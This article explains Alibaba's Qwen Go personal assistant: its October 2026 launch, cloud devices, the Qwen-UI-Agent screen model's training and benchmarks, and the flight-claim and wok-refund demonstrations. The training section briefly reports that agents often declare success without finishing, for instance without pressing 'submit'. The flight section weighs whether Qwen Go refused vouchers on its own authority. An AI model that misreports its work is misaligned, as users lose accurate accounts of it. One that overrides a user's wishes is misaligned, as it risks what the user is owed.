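# Qwen Go, Alibaba's personal AI assistant for claims, bookings and shopping

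## What is Qwen Go, and what did Alibaba announce in October 2026?

Qwen Go (千问Go！) is a personal AI assistant from the Chinese internet company Alibaba, available in its consumer AI app, the Qwen app. Besides answering questions, it can look through a user's past orders, file a claim for a delayed flight, ask a shop for a refund or call a restaurant to book a table. Alibaba announced it on 13 October 2026 and at first offered access through a waiting list. By early December anyone could have it make phone calls for free, but two of its more ambitious features still seem to have been invitation-only.

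Alibaba is best known for online shopping and also runs a very large cloud-computing business. Its revenue in the quarter ending in September 2026 was RMB 271.5 billion, up 10% from a year earlier, according to the Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报 (*股价巨震，阿里业绩出炉，AI、算力业务爆发*, 2026). AI cloud and computing services brought in RMB 61.0 billion, up 53%.

Qwen (千问, sometimes spelled Qianwen) is the name of both Alibaba's family of large AI models and the app. On 22 September, Alibaba announced that Qwen 4 was in training, according to Media OutReach Newswire's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026). By 19 November, when the company published its results, it had released Qwen4-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), according to 程's *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* (2026). Qwen Go came out between those two dates, and the plan behind it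 relied on the older Qwen 3.8 series.

The Qwen app is the consumer product and has been in public testing since November 2025. It covers dozens of areas, including shopping, travel, study, personal finance and health, according to Qwen's October notice, or more than 20 service areas, according to the November results.

Several other Alibaba businesses hold the orders, bookings and files that Qwen Go works on. Taobao is the shopping platform. Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate, runs Alipay, which handles payments. Fliggy sells flights and hotel rooms, Amap is a map app that people also use to hail cars, and Damai sells tickets to concerts and other events. Quark started as a browser and search app and now also stores users' files online.

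### What a personal agent does that a chatbot does not

A personal agent is an AI system that carries out everyday tasks in a person's own accounts, beyond answering questions. When a flight is delayed, a chatbot will explain the compensation rules and perhaps draft a letter, but the passenger still has to find the booking, open the travel app, wait for customer service and argue. A personal agent takes over those tasks. In September, Yicai Global's *Alibaba Launches New Qwen AI Phone Solution With Honor as First Adopter* reported Alibaba's slogan for this change, that AI phones should turn from "answerers" into "doers".

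A chatbot can be useful with only a good model, but an agent also needs permission to enter the user's accounts and a way to act in them. It also has to cope when a step fails, because errands rarely go as planned. For example, the phone line may be busy, or the shop may offer a voucher when the customer wanted cash. *千问Go！”即将发布，AI已能协商航班理赔、预约场馆* (2026), published by 每日经济新闻 (National Business Daily) on launch day, lists similar practical hurdles for products of this kind: the model's own ability, permission to operate other companies' platforms, and a wide enough range of connected services.

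The word "personal" also implies that the assistant fits its work to one person's circumstances. The newspaper's example is a user buying a refrigerator during the Double 11 sales, China's big November shopping festival. The assistant has to work out which subsidies and coupons this buyer can use, what the old refrigerator is worth as a trade-in, and what delivery and installation will add, then keep the total, not just the listed price, within the buyer's budget. This example involves using one person's details for a single purchase. The newspaper cautioned that the early cases did not yet show the assistant learning someone's habits over months.

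### How the Qwen app got there

Alibaba gradually added errand services to the Qwen app over about a year. It seems to have added ride-hailing in March 2026 and the link to Taobao in May. 每日经济新闻 dated shopping, ride-hailing and courier services to the start of 2026, so some form of shopping may have come before the Taobao link.

The features that look most like precursors to Qwen Go came to the Qwen app in August. TechNode's *Alibaba Adds Scheduled Tasks and Office Assistant to Qwen App* (2026) reported on 7 August that the app could now run scheduled tasks, such as compiling industry news or sorting email. A new office assistant could connect to the user's notes, calendar and email, operate a web browser, process files and write office documents. A user could start a job on a phone and have a PC carry it out. The app was therefore already operating software on people's behalf two months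 before Qwen Go, although for desk work. Three days later, Alibaba began selling the app's first paid membership, which was for the office assistant, according to 智东西's *刚刚，千问推出付费版* (2026).

In the same month, Alibaba opened a platform where other companies could build agents for people to use inside the Qwen app, according to China Economic Review's *Alibaba opens Qwen to AI agent developers* (2026). The first partners came from more than ten sectors and included the courier SF Express, the home-rental platform Ziroom and the appliance maker Midea. The SF Express agent, for instance, could recall a saved address and arrange a delivery from an ordinary sentence. Alibaba also connected two services of its own, Quark and the logistics company Cainiao. Outside services were on this platform only because their owners had chosen to join, whereas Qwen Go, according to early descriptions, operates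 any platform the user authorises.

The last step before the launch came in late September at the Apsara Conference, Alibaba Cloud's annual technology event. According to 每日经济新闻, the Qwen team presented its plan there to build a personal AI assistant for each user on the agent abilities of the Qwen 3.8 models. Qwen Go is easy to confuse with Qwen Intelligence, which came out of the same conference. *Alibaba Launches Qwen Intelligence to Power Next-Generation Agentic Smartphones* (Zhang, 2026), published on Alibaba's own news site, describes Qwen Intelligence as a package for smartphone manufacturers. Honor was the first phone maker to adopt it. Qwen Go is for consumers, who need only the Qwen app and can use any brand of phone.

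### What happened on 13 October

On the morning of 13 October 2026, several Chinese outlets reported that a product named Qwen Go was about to appear. Qwen announced it around midday.

The earliest of the morning reports seems to be 凤凰网科技's *千问升级个人AI助理，推出Personal Agent“千问Go！* (2026), published at 10:23 by the technology desk of the news portal Ifeng. 每日经济新闻 followed at 10:48, and the business news organisation Yicai at 11:30 with a short item by 陈 (2026), *阿里千问将推出Personal Agent千问Go*. All three described the launch as imminent. They are not fully independent, because the Ifeng and Yicai items contain an almost identical sentence saying that Qwen can query and operate authorised platforms by itself, compare options and telephone service providers. Ifeng presented this as something it had found through hands-on use, and Yicai as something its reporter had learned. Both most likely drew on a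 common briefing text, in which case the sentence is the company's description of its product rather than a test result.

Qwen announced Qwen Go on its official account on the messaging app WeChat, describing it as a personal AI assistant embedded in the Qwen app. 三言科技's *千问推出个人AI助理「千问Go！」* (2026), which relayed the notice at 12:49, reported that a page for requesting access had opened in the app that day and that users could join a waiting list, from which Qwen would admit people gradually. Qwen promised that the assistant could handle more kinds of personal business, in more fields, than the app had managed before. Shortly after two o'clock, the trade site ITBear, in ITBear科技资讯's *千问回应"千问 Go！"传闻* (2026), treated the notice as a reply to the morning's speculation. It corrected the mistaken belief that Qwen Go was a separate app, explaining that it was a mode of the existing Qwen app and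 that access would open in batches.

Readers who followed the story in English could easily have missed this. TechNode's *Alibaba prepares Qwen Go personal AI assistant for claims, bookings and shopping* (2026) appeared at about 3:30 p.m. Beijing time, more than two and a half hours after 三言科技 relayed the notice. It still described Alibaba as "preparing to introduce" the assistant because it summarised the morning article from 每日经济新闻. Both versions were accurate when their sources wrote them, but the notice is the one to go by.

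The notice, as relayed, was general about what Qwen Go could do. The list of first tasks comes from the press and from people who already had test access:

- claiming compensation for a delayed flight;
- getting refunds under price protection, a shop's promise to pay back the difference if an item gets cheaper within a set time after purchase;
- arranging a car service for a given model, garage and time;
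- booking a sports venue, such as a badminton court, to suit the user's preferred hours;
- comparing prices before a purchase.

ITBear's list was longer and included restaurant bookings, show tickets and job applications. By launch day, the only successes on public record were two small payments that users reported receiving, RMB 70 from a flight claim and RMB 52 from a Taobao refund. 每日经济新闻 reported that Qwen Go had tried to contact a garage about a car service and to book a badminton court, but not whether it succeeded.

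### What Alibaba added afterwards, and who could use it

Ten days later, Alibaba added My Apps (我的应用), which builds small, lasting applications from a spoken or written request, with no programming by the user. 财经网's *「千问Go!」上线“我的应用”，支持搭建长期、可分享的专属应用* (2026), dated 23 October, gave examples such as an event sign-up page, interactive teaching material and a helper for booking fitness classes. Users can share the applications, and the data in them keep updating. Meoo (秒悟), an Alibaba Cloud platform, automatically assembles each application, sets up its database and puts it online.

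The same report describes Cloud Pro (云端Pro), which operates a cloud phone and a cloud computer, virtual devices on Alibaba's servers where Qwen Go runs apps for the user. If the user agrees, My Apps can work with Cloud Pro and draw on data from Taobao, Damai and Quark's file storage, all owned by Alibaba. On 23 October, both features were in an invitation test. Users could join a queue in the Qwen app, and Qwen was reportedly speeding up admissions.

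From 11 to 13 November, during the Double 11 sales, Alibaba offered discounts on Qwen Go membership. The tiers had the same three names as the office-assistant membership from August, so this was probably an expanded version of that subscription. According to ITBear科技资讯's *千问Go！会员限时优惠13日24点截止，首月最低9.9元* (2026), members got larger usage allowances and priority access to My Apps and Cloud Pro, which the site still described as invitation-test features a month after the launch.

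ITBear described Qwen Go as the assistant built into the Qwen app, sold by subscription to anyone, and labelled only those two features as invitation-only. That suggests the basic mode had opened to ordinary users by mid-November. But this is only an inference from a trade site's description of a sale, and we would need a notice from Qwen to confirm when the original waiting list ended.

On 25 November, Alibaba opened Qwen Go's phone calling to everyone, the only feature for which it clearly did so. The user tells Qwen Go whom to call and what to ask, and authorises the call; the assistant then makes it and reports back. 可 (2026), in *千问Go全面开放免费代打电话服务，支持订餐厅、找快递、寻失物*, gives typical uses such as booking a private room at a restaurant, asking a hotel about lost property and checking on a delivery. Users can also schedule calls for later. 袁 (2026), in *千问Go全面开放免费代打电话服务*, reports that the service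 is free for all users. Qwen Go could already phone service providers, according to reports of 13 October, so the November change widened access to an existing ability.

In early December, anyone with the Qwen app could ask Qwen Go to make a call. My Apps and Cloud Pro probably still required an invitation, since the last dated report on them is ITBear's of 12 November and there has been no sign of a wider opening since. For Cloud Pro, that is a significant restriction. Beyond phone calls, Alibaba's larger promise in October was an assistant that could go into a person's apps and sort things out there. When that means using an app on a cloud phone, Qwen Go needs Cloud Pro, which most people were probably still waiting for.

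## How does Qwen Go operate apps, websites and phone calls?

Qwen Go does much of its work by looking at an app's screen, tapping or typing something, and looking again, as a person would. The apps run on a virtual phone and a virtual computer in Alibaba's cloud. For some errands, Qwen Go also phones a business or writes to its customer service. Alibaba does not seem to have published a technical description of the product. The best evidence comes from a hands-on press test in November and the technical report on Qwen-UI-Agent, a screen-operating model that Alibaba released in August and that may or may not be part of Qwen Go.

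### Service interfaces and screens

An assistant can order a taxi in two ways. It can use a service interface, or API, to send the ride-hailing company's server a structured message with the pickup point and destination, and the server returns a price and a driver. It can also open the ride-hailing app and press the on-screen buttons designed for people.

The interface is faster and more reliable than tapping through screens, because one exchange of messages can replace a dozen taps, and redesigned menus and pop-up advertisements don't affect it. But the assistant can use an interface only if the company has built one and given the assistant access, and only for the functions the company included. A shop's interface might let the assistant place an order but not dispute the price afterwards.

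An agent that operates the screen can do almost anything a person can do in an app. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (Zhou, Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the main attraction of GUI agents, which can work "without requiring every service to expose a dedicated API". They are slow, however, because every step needs a fresh screenshot, a model run and a wait for the app to respond. The report calls the accumulated delay a major obstacle to practical use. In one demonstration, the agent took 27 steps to look up an address on Amap, find the most popular café nearby on the review app Dianping, and gather coffee recommendations from the social network RedNote.

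The same researchers examined every failure of Qwen 3.7 Plus, a general-purpose Alibaba model, in their tests on real phones. The model misread the page in 24.7% of the failures and never found a function buried deep in the app in 19.5%. In 18.2%, an advertisement, a blank page or a CAPTCHA (a test to keep out bots) disrupted it. In 14.3%, it kept repeating an action that had no effect. In another 9.1%, it failed to set a slider or date wheel because it swiped too far in one direction and then too far in the other.

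The Qwen app's earlier errand features probably relied mostly on service interfaces. Qwen's October notice credited them to Alibaba's own businesses and its open platform, where direct connections are easy to arrange. 硬AI, an AI news account, described typical requests as short, with a clear goal, such as a taxi home or beef on rice for lunch. The August office assistant could connect to the work apps DingTalk, Feishu and WeCom, as well as Notion and Tencent's online documents, according to 爱范儿's *独家体验｜千问大更新，把 Agent 装进了电脑和手机* (2026). It could also operate a browser, so the older features did not rely only on interfaces.

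Qwen Go adds screen operation on a much larger scale, which suits errands with no fixed sequence of steps. A refund claim may start with an order the user only half remembers and end in an argument about vouchers, and a company is unlikely to have built an interface for that. Qwen Go probably still uses direct connections where they exist. For example, it can link directly to a user's Quark account if Quark is on their phone.

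### How the screen loop works

A GUI agent repeats one short cycle until it finishes or gives up. It captures the screen, interprets what is there, chooses an action, carries it out, and captures the screen again to see whether the action worked. If it did not, the agent tries again or takes another route. The researchers behind Qwen-UI-Agent write the central step as

(r, a) = π(I, o, h)

Here π is the model, I is the user's instruction, o is what the agent observes (usually a screenshot), and h is the history of everything the agent has seen and done. The model produces a passage of reasoning, r, and one or more actions, a. The history is important because a screenshot alone does not show whether the agent has already tried a button.

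In this invented example, a user asks what they paid for a frying pan in September. The run uses the actions available to Qwen-UI-Agent and includes some of the difficulties its developers describe.

The agent opens Taobao and takes a screenshot, which shows a sale banner covering the page. The model recognises the banner as an obstacle and outputs a click, with coordinates, on the cross in its corner. The next screenshot shows the home page, so the agent clicks the tab for the user's account and then the list of orders. If Taobao has logged the user out, the agent has to stop and ask for help.

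Next it needs the search box, which already contains grey hint text from the app. A model that mistakes the hint for something a user typed may try to delete it over and over, as Qwen 3.7 Plus did on real phones. A better-trained agent types over it. It can also click the box, type "frying pan" and press enter in a single turn, since it hardly needs a new screenshot between those actions.

The list now shows two pans, one from March and one from September. The agent opens the September order and checks that the amount shown is the sum paid, not the list price. Then it ends the task and reports the amount. If the search had found nothing, perhaps because the seller called the pan a "titanium wok", the agent could have scrolled through the September orders instead.

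The check is easy to skip. A model may fill in a refund form correctly and report success without pressing "submit". Qwen-UI-Agent is trained to avoid this error, which its developers consider common.

Qwen Go may also switch between phone calls and apps when one route fails. In a flight-delay claim that a user shared, it first phoned the airline but ran into a calling fault and an automated voice system, 硬AI reported, so it returned to the app and wrote to customer service there. A phone call follows a similar cycle of listening, deciding and speaking, but it leaves less room for delays and mistakes. An agent can study a screenshot for ten seconds without harm, but a person left waiting that long on the phone will probably hang up, and the agent can't undo something it has said. Alibaba does not seem to have explained what speech system makes the calls.

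### The cloud phone, the cloud computer and the user's own computer

The most detailed look at the devices is *实测阿里版Muse* (2026), a hands-on test by the technology site 智东西 that the portal 网易 (NetEase) published on 3 November. Qwen Go's "cloud" tab lets users choose between a cloud phone, a cloud computer and their local computer.

The two cloud devices come with the apps that Qwen Go currently supports. The phone has Taobao, Damai and a few others, and the computer has the Chrome browser, Quark and VS Code, a program for writing software. What Qwen Go could do on these devices depended on this fairly short list, although a GUI agent can in principle work in any app. The tester had it find a board game on Taobao and add it to the cart, save wallpapers to Quark's online storage, and write a city-building game on the cloud computer.

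A cloud phone is a full Android system that runs on a server, sends its screen to the user as live video and receives the user's taps. Alibaba already sells cloud phones to businesses. Alibaba Cloud's *What is Cloud Phone?* describes them as running on servers with Arm processors, the type of chip found in most phones. Qwen Go may use the same product, although Alibaba has not confirmed this. The user can watch the device while the assistant works and take over at any time.

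A task can also continue after the user closes the Qwen app, because the app only displays the cloud device where Taobao is running, and that device stays on. 网易's headline describes Qwen Go as online 24 hours a day, seven days a week. An agent that worked on the user's own phone would need the phone to stay on and might occupy its screen. A cloud task can still stall if it reaches a step that only the user can complete, such as a payment.

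The drawback is that a cloud phone, as a second phone, starts without any of the user's logins. The cloud computer keeps its own logins too. Even after linking Quark through the phone, the tester had to scan a code to log in again before viewing the stored files on the cloud computer.

The local-computer option instead has the assistant work on the user's own machine, where the files already are. The November test did not cover this option. In August, the office assistant in the Qwen app had a similar switch. 爱范儿 found that users could change "cloud" to "local computer" on their phone and control the PC remotely. Presumably the PC has to stay on for this.

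### Scheduled tasks and My Apps

A scheduled task is a stored instruction that runs at a set time. In the August version of the Qwen app, 爱范儿 asked for a daily digest of AI news. At the set time, the app opened a new conversation by itself, picked two "skills" (ready-made procedures for a type of job), searched for the day's news, tidied the results and added them to a web page on the computer. Qwen Go also has scheduled tasks, which probably start in much the same way.

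They are especially useful with My Apps. Meoo sets up a database for each application, so a sign-up form, for example, can keep a record of who has signed up. Meoo also puts the application online, so neither the user's phone nor the cloud phone has to host it.

One application that uses personal data from Cloud Pro is an electronic album of ticket stubs, which My Apps builds from a person's past Damai orders, according to the technology news site IT之家. An album like this may need data only once, while other applications need a steady supply.

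The November tester asked for an application that would give live updates on concerts by six singers, help get tickets and show the cost of travelling to each concert from Beijing. Qwen Go collected the concert information from Damai, built the application and scheduled a task to fetch the information again every day. Daily checks are a sensible way to keep a page up to date, but they don't provide the live updates the tester wanted. If Damai announces a sale an hour after the daily check, the application will not show it until the next day, and popular concerts can sell out well before then. More frequent checks would help, but Qwen Go may have to go through Damai's screens again for each one.

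### Qwen-UI-Agent

Alibaba released Qwen-UI-Agent on 20 August 2026. 陈 (2026), in *阿里把AI扔进100台真机里“军训”，玩转各种屏幕！这和AI手机还有啥区别？*, reported that its main version has 27 billion parameters and builds on the Qwen 3.5 models. Two other versions have 4 billion and 35 billion parameters, and the larger of these uses only 3 billion at a time, which reduces the computation it needs. The model continues an earlier family that Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) presented in *MAI-UI Technical Report* in December 2025. Kira (2026), in *Qwen-UI-Agent review*, called it "the best phone agent you cannot run yet", as it was not available to download.

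#### Actions

On a screen, the model can click, double-click, press and hold, drag, type, open an app, press a system button such as "back", or wait. Although it specialises in screens, it can also run a text command on the computer, call a service interface, ask the user a question, or end the task and declare success or failure.

Text commands are useful on computers, where one line can rename a hundred files. In two sets of computer tasks, they made up 40.7% and 55.1% of the model's actions. The model also sent about 40% of its actions in batches, averaging 3.1 actions per batch, which saves a screenshot and a round of reasoning each time. In one case, it filled in an email with 21 consecutive actions and stopped only when a file-selection window opened, because it could not predict what the window would contain.

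The model found a way around its own slowness in one task, which was to score 100 points in a browser game where a dinosaur jumps over cacti. The cacti keep moving while the model thinks, so it was too slow to choose each jump separately. It wrote a small program to monitor the screen and press the keys, and corrected the program after each failed attempt. The final version survived for 60 seconds and scored 156 points.

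#### Training on real phones

GUI agents usually train in simulators, where developers can reset every app to a known state. Real phones are less predictable, and the team considers Chinese ones especially hard because the big apps have so many functions and pop-ups. It therefore set up more than 100 physical phones with over 150 apps, real accounts and real network connections.

A scheduling program tracks which phones, accounts and connections are working and uses those for each task. Each phone can run several apps at once on separate virtual screens, which increased the number of practice runs about twentyfold. A second AI system, called the User Agent, supplies missing details, obtains explicit confirmation for payments and hands control to the user at a CAPTCHA. Most practice runs still came from simulators, up to 10,000 of which ran at once.

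#### Training data and method

AI systems also produce most of the training material. Strong models invent tasks, prepare the apps and files each task needs, and write programs to check the outcome. Other models judge the attempts step by step, so the team can use the good parts of a failed run. After each round, an AI system sorts the failures by cause and plans new tasks for the most serious weaknesses. The researchers found that current models could not run this process reliably on their own, so people still supervise it and correct errors.

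The training has three stages. In the first, the model imitates successful runs. The team trains separate specialist models for areas such as phones, computers and the web, and then merges them into a single model.

The second stage rewards individual actions. It targets six recurring errors, including clicking a similar-looking icon, finishing too early and going round in circles. The reward for an action is

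r = F × (w₁C + w₂CQ − λ₁S − λ₂L)

F is 1 if the action has a valid format and 0 otherwise. C measures whether the action is the right type, and Q measures whether its details are right, such as how close a click came to its target. S penalises mistakes with sensitive actions, and L penalises repetition. The w and λ terms are weights. Because C also multiplies Q, a precise click gets no reward if the model should have typed. This stage raised the model's score from 72.9% to 82.4% on a test set of repetitive loops, and from 81.0% to 86.2% on tasks that models tend to end too early.

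The last stage rewards whole tasks, some of them more than 100 steps long. The model attempts the same task several times, and a checking program gives each attempt a 1 for success or a 0 for failure. The training method then compares each attempt with the group:

advantage = (result − group average) ÷ (group standard deviation + ε)

The small number ε only prevents division by zero. If two out of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the successful behaviour more likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so the team concentrates on tasks the model can sometimes do. After this stage, the model more often checked its work before finishing and less often declared success on a task it had failed.

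#### Benchmark scores

The table gives the percentage scores the team reported for the 27-billion version and several competitors. The first three columns cover phone tasks, OSWorld-Verified covers desktop software, and WebArena covers websites. Seed 2.1 Pro is from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. A dash means the team gave no score.

| Model | MobileWorld-Real | AndroidDaily | MobileWorld | OSWorld-Verified | WebArena |
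|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-UI-Agent (27B) | 92.2 | 97.5 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 73.6 |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 88.7 | 95.2 | 73.2 | 78.8 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.2 | 93.8 | 58.1 | 76.2 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.4 | 92.6 | 70.1 | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | – | 78.7 | 69.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.7 | 93.0 | 67.5 | 83.4 | 71.9 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 72.7 | 79.8 | 62.3 | 73.3 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.6 | 67.6 | 55.6 | 73.1 | 55.8 |

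Qwen-UI-Agent leads on phone tasks, although it is a fairly small model. The largest model in the earlier MAI-UI family has 235 billion parameters and scored only 39.7% on MobileWorld, which runs in a simulator. Claude Opus 4.8 led on computer tasks. All the models scored low on OSWorld-v2, a harder set of long computer tasks. Qwen-UI-Agent fully completed 13.9% of them and Claude Opus 4.8 20.6%.

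MobileWorld-Real is the closest of these tests to what Qwen Go does, with 409 everyday tasks in 104 apps on real phones. But Alibaba designed it, and three of its rules affect how well the 92.2% result applies to real errands.

- The score leaves out runs that failed because of the environment, such as an expired login, a CAPTCHA or a network fault. A user would count those as failures.
- The team avoided tasks that depend on a particular past order, shopping cart or bank card, because it could not restore those reliably between runs. Past orders are exactly what refunds and flight claims are about.
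- AI judges decided which runs had succeeded, by a majority vote of five. They agreed with human experts in 92.8% of 666 sample runs. Their mistakes went in both directions about equally often, so they probably did not inflate the scores much.

The lead over Seed 2.1 Pro on this test is 3.5 percentage points, or about 14 tasks, and might well shrink if the test were repeated. The lead over Qwen 3.7 Plus, Alibaba's general model from a few months earlier, is almost 20 points. That is good evidence that special training for screens helps, at least compared with that model.

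### Which model runs Qwen Go?

Alibaba does not seem to have named the model behind Qwen Go. The closest evidence is a 每日经济新闻 report that Qwen Go continues the direction of September's plan for a personal assistant based on Qwen 3.8. Qwen 3.8 is therefore the most likely model at launch, at least for understanding requests and planning. Qwen4-Max came out after the launch, and Alibaba could have switched to it without users noticing.

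Qwen-UI-Agent might do the tapping and typing. Its developers describe a system in which a planning model divides up an errand and hands the screen work to Qwen-UI-Agent, and Qwen 3.8 could be that planning model. Qwen-UI-Agent was also trained to use Chinese apps and to hand control back to the user, and Qwen Go needs to do both. But *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* does not mention Qwen Go, and Qwen 3.8 may be able to operate screens well enough by itself. The link is plausible but unconfirmed, so Qwen-UI-Agent's 92.2% on MobileWorld-Real should not be taken as Qwen Go's completion rate.

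## What happened in the flight-delay and refund demonstrations?

On launch day, people with early access to Qwen Go reported two payments, RMB 70 (about ten US dollars) after a late flight and RMB 52 after a wok they had bought dropped in price. Qwen Go had to argue with customer service to get the flight payment. For the wok, it had to find a refund function the user had heard of but did not know how to use.

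### The flight claim

硬AI gives the fullest account, drawing on a video the user shared. She had bought return tickets between the Chinese cities of Lanzhou and Hangzhou. One flight had left late, but she could not remember which. She asked Qwen Go to talk to customer service in the app about compensation, and gave it no date, airline or flight number.

Qwen Go opened the booking platform on its cloud device, logged in and looked for her orders. The order pages did not clearly mark any flight as late, and there were four orders to check, each with a different airline. Qwen Go went through them one by one and, using information from customer service, settled on China Eastern flight MU2445.

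After its phone call to the airline failed, Qwen Go found how to reach a human agent on the order page and made its case in writing. Customer service offered flight vouchers worth RMB 70 in total. The user did not want vouchers, so Qwen Go refused them and said it would accept only cash. After several more rounds, RMB 70 arrived in her Alipay account.

So the bargaining changed the compensation from a voucher to cash but didn't increase the amount. Cash is still better, since a flight voucher is useful only to someone who flies again and remembers to use it. But most accounts leave out the size of the voucher offer. TechNode, for example, wrote that Qwen Go "negotiated RMB 70 in cash compensation", which readers could easily take to mean that the airline had first offered nothing.

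Bargaining sometimes changes the amount. In one of the shopping cases in Vista看天下's *“商家求顾客不要用AI砍价”上热搜* (2026), a November magazine feature, a shop offered RMB 30 off a trench coat and Qwen got the discount raised to RMB 40.

### Where the accounts differ

The reports disagree about whom Qwen Go phoned. 硬AI reports that it called the airline, while 每日经济新闻 reports that the failed call was to the booking platform's customer service. 新立场NewPosition's *千问Go* (2026), a commentary published that evening, says Qwen Go tried to contact both. 快科技's *千问推出Personal Agent“千问Go”* (2026) mentions no failed call. The difference affects how to interpret the payment, because an airline has published terms on delays, whereas a booking platform that pays for an airline's late flight is probably trying to keep a customer.

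The reports also differ on how Qwen Go found the flight. 每日经济新闻 and 快科技 say it checked past orders against flight-status information, which sounds quick and conclusive. 硬AI says it worked by elimination and needed hints from customer service. Both accounts could be true of the same run if the flight-status information was incomplete.

Reports quote the refusal in three different versions. The shortest, in 快科技, is "I want cash compensation!" The quotations may be different messages from one long chat, or some may be paraphrases.

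The reports leave some doubt about who decided to turn down the vouchers. 硬AI writes that the user would not accept them and that Qwen Go then returned to the chat. 网易's *记不清是哪趟航班延误，千问Go帮用户争取到70元现金赔偿* (2026), a 封面新闻 (Cover News) report, also describes Qwen Go as acting on her wishes. 每日经济新闻 says only that the AI pressed for cash. Her opening request, as quoted, did not mention cash, so she probably added that instruction when she saw the offer. If Qwen Go had refused on its own, it would have risked her compensation, because customer service might have withdrawn the vouchers and offered nothing else.

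### Was the RMB 70 an entitlement, an insurance payment or goodwill?

The Chinese government does not set a compensation amount for flight delays. Under the Ministry of Transport's *航班正常管理规定* (2016), a regulation on flight punctuality that took effect in January 2017, each Chinese airline must state in its conditions of carriage whether it compensates passengers for delays. If it does, it must also state the conditions, amounts and method of payment. An airline may therefore pay nothing if it says so, and the regulation does not require compensation to be in cash.

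Liu Guangcai, an aviation-law researcher who helped draft the regulation, defended this approach in an interview carried by 浙江在线 (2016). Liu argued that airlines should make such decisions without government interference, and that passengers can compare terms before choosing an airline. *公共航空运输旅客服务管理规定* (2021), a later regulation on passenger service, still has airlines write their own conditions but generally bars them from applying new restrictions to tickets already bought.

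The 2016 regulation is stricter about meals and hotels. If a flight leaves its first airport late because of maintenance, scheduling or crew problems, the airline has to provide them. If the cause is weather, air traffic control or a security check, the airline only has to help arrange them, and the passenger pays.

Airlines make the same distinction when they pay compensation. 中新网 (2017), the website of China News Service, compared the terms that 42 airlines published when the regulation took effect. None of them paid for delays outside its control. For delays that an airline caused, the main patterns were these:

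| Airline (January 2017) | Delay of 4 to under 8 hours | Delay of 8 hours or more |
|---|---|---|
| China Southern, Air China and others | RMB 200 | RMB 400 |
| China Eastern, Shanghai Airlines | at least RMB 200 | at least RMB 400 |
| Spring Airlines and seven others | nothing | nothing |

Some of the remaining airlines paid RMB 100 less or added a separate band for delays of four to six hours. These figures are almost ten years old. For a recent China Eastern flight, the relevant terms are in Article 9 of the airline's *General Conditions for Transportation of Passenger and Baggage* (January 2026).

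RMB 70 does not match any of the amounts in the table, or the rates that were RMB 100 lower. None of the accounts gives the length or cause of MU2445's delay, which would determine what the airline owed. If the flight was two hours late, or a storm held it up, China Eastern probably owed nothing and the RMB 70 was goodwill from the airline or the platform. If the airline caused a delay of five hours and its 2017 minimum still applied, the passenger had a right to at least RMB 200, and Qwen Go settled for about a third of that.

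Insurance is a third possibility. 财经网's *千问升级个人AI助理，推出Personal Agent“千问Go！”* (2026) calls the money 理赔款, a word that usually means a payout on an insurance claim. But delay insurance works differently from what 硬AI describes. Under 众安保险's *附加航班延误或取消团体保险条款（互联网-银行卡专用 2024 版）* (2024), for example, the insurer pays once the delay reaches the length named in the policy, which also specifies how to measure it, such as from scheduled to actual departure or from scheduled to actual arrival. An insurer would have little reason to offer flight vouchers first, or to give in after a few rounds of chat.

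The compensation was most likely a goodwill gesture, given the odd sum, the vouchers and the room for haggling. 每日经济新闻 wrote that Qwen Go had confirmed an eligible delay, but didn't explain under whose rules. No report mentions Qwen Go looking up China Eastern's conditions or asking how late the flight was and why. A person who knew the system would start with those checks and also check for insurance. Some credit cards cover delays on tickets bought with the card, and 中新网 reported that one traveller received RMB 300 this way after a 20-hour delay.

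The regulation requires airlines to provide written proof of a delay on request. It also lets passengers complain to the airline, the ticket seller or the aviation authority. Chinese airlines and ticket sellers must give a substantive reply within ten working days.

### The Taobao refund

The second user had heard that Taobao refunds buyers who have paid too much, but did not know how to claim. According to 网易, Qwen Go opened Taobao, found its price-protection centre (价保中心) and checked the user's orders one by one. One qualified, for an uncoated non-stick wok whose price had fallen since the purchase. Qwen Go then submitted the claim with the "one-click price protection" function, and the user received RMB 52.

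The refund depends on what the buyer paid, not the list price. In an invented example, a wok has a list price of RMB 299, and the buyer pays RMB 259 after using a coupon. Ten days later it sells for RMB 239. If the protection period is still running, the refund is 259 − 239 = RMB 20. An assistant that subtracted the new price from the list price would wrongly promise RMB 60.

每日经济新闻 lists the steps Qwen Go should follow, based on a description supplied by Qwen. It looks up the orders, checks the protection period, current price and sum paid for each, applies for refunds on those that qualify, and confirms the amount and when the money will arrive. A buyer could do much the same by hand, but comparing prices becomes tedious with many orders, and a buyer who doesn't apply before the protection period ends loses the refund.

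How much of this work Qwen Go saved depends on what Taobao's "one-click" function does. If Taobao compares the prices itself, a user who knows where the button is can get the refund in under a minute, and Qwen Go's main contribution was finding the button. That still helped this user, who would probably never have claimed the refund otherwise.

The wok refund was a much easier case than the flight delay. Qwen Go did not have to persuade anyone, because a rule determined whether the user would get a refund and how much. The process also took place inside an app Alibaba owns. The case is therefore better evidence that Qwen Go can navigate Taobao than that it can win a dispute.

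Price protection may work better as a scheduled task than as a single request. A check every few days would catch price cuts before the protection period ran out, whereas this user happened to ask when one order qualified. The launch-day reports describe only the single check.

### The refrigerator

The refrigerator task involves more arithmetic. Qwen Go compares Taobao prices for the same model and only has to send an alert, not buy anything, when the full cost to this buyer falls below RMB 4,500.

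The final price is

final price = list price − subsidy − coupon − trade-in value + delivery and installation

Here are two invented offers for the same refrigerator, in RMB:

| | Shop A | Shop B |
|---|---|---|
| List price | 5,400 | 4,900 |
| Subsidy | −600 | 0 |
| Coupon | −300 | −200 |
| Trade-in value | −150 | 0 |
| Delivery and installation | +100 | +80 |
| **Final price** | **4,450** | **4,780** |

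Shop B looks RMB 500 cheaper in the search results but costs RMB 330 more in the end. Only Shop A should set off the alert.

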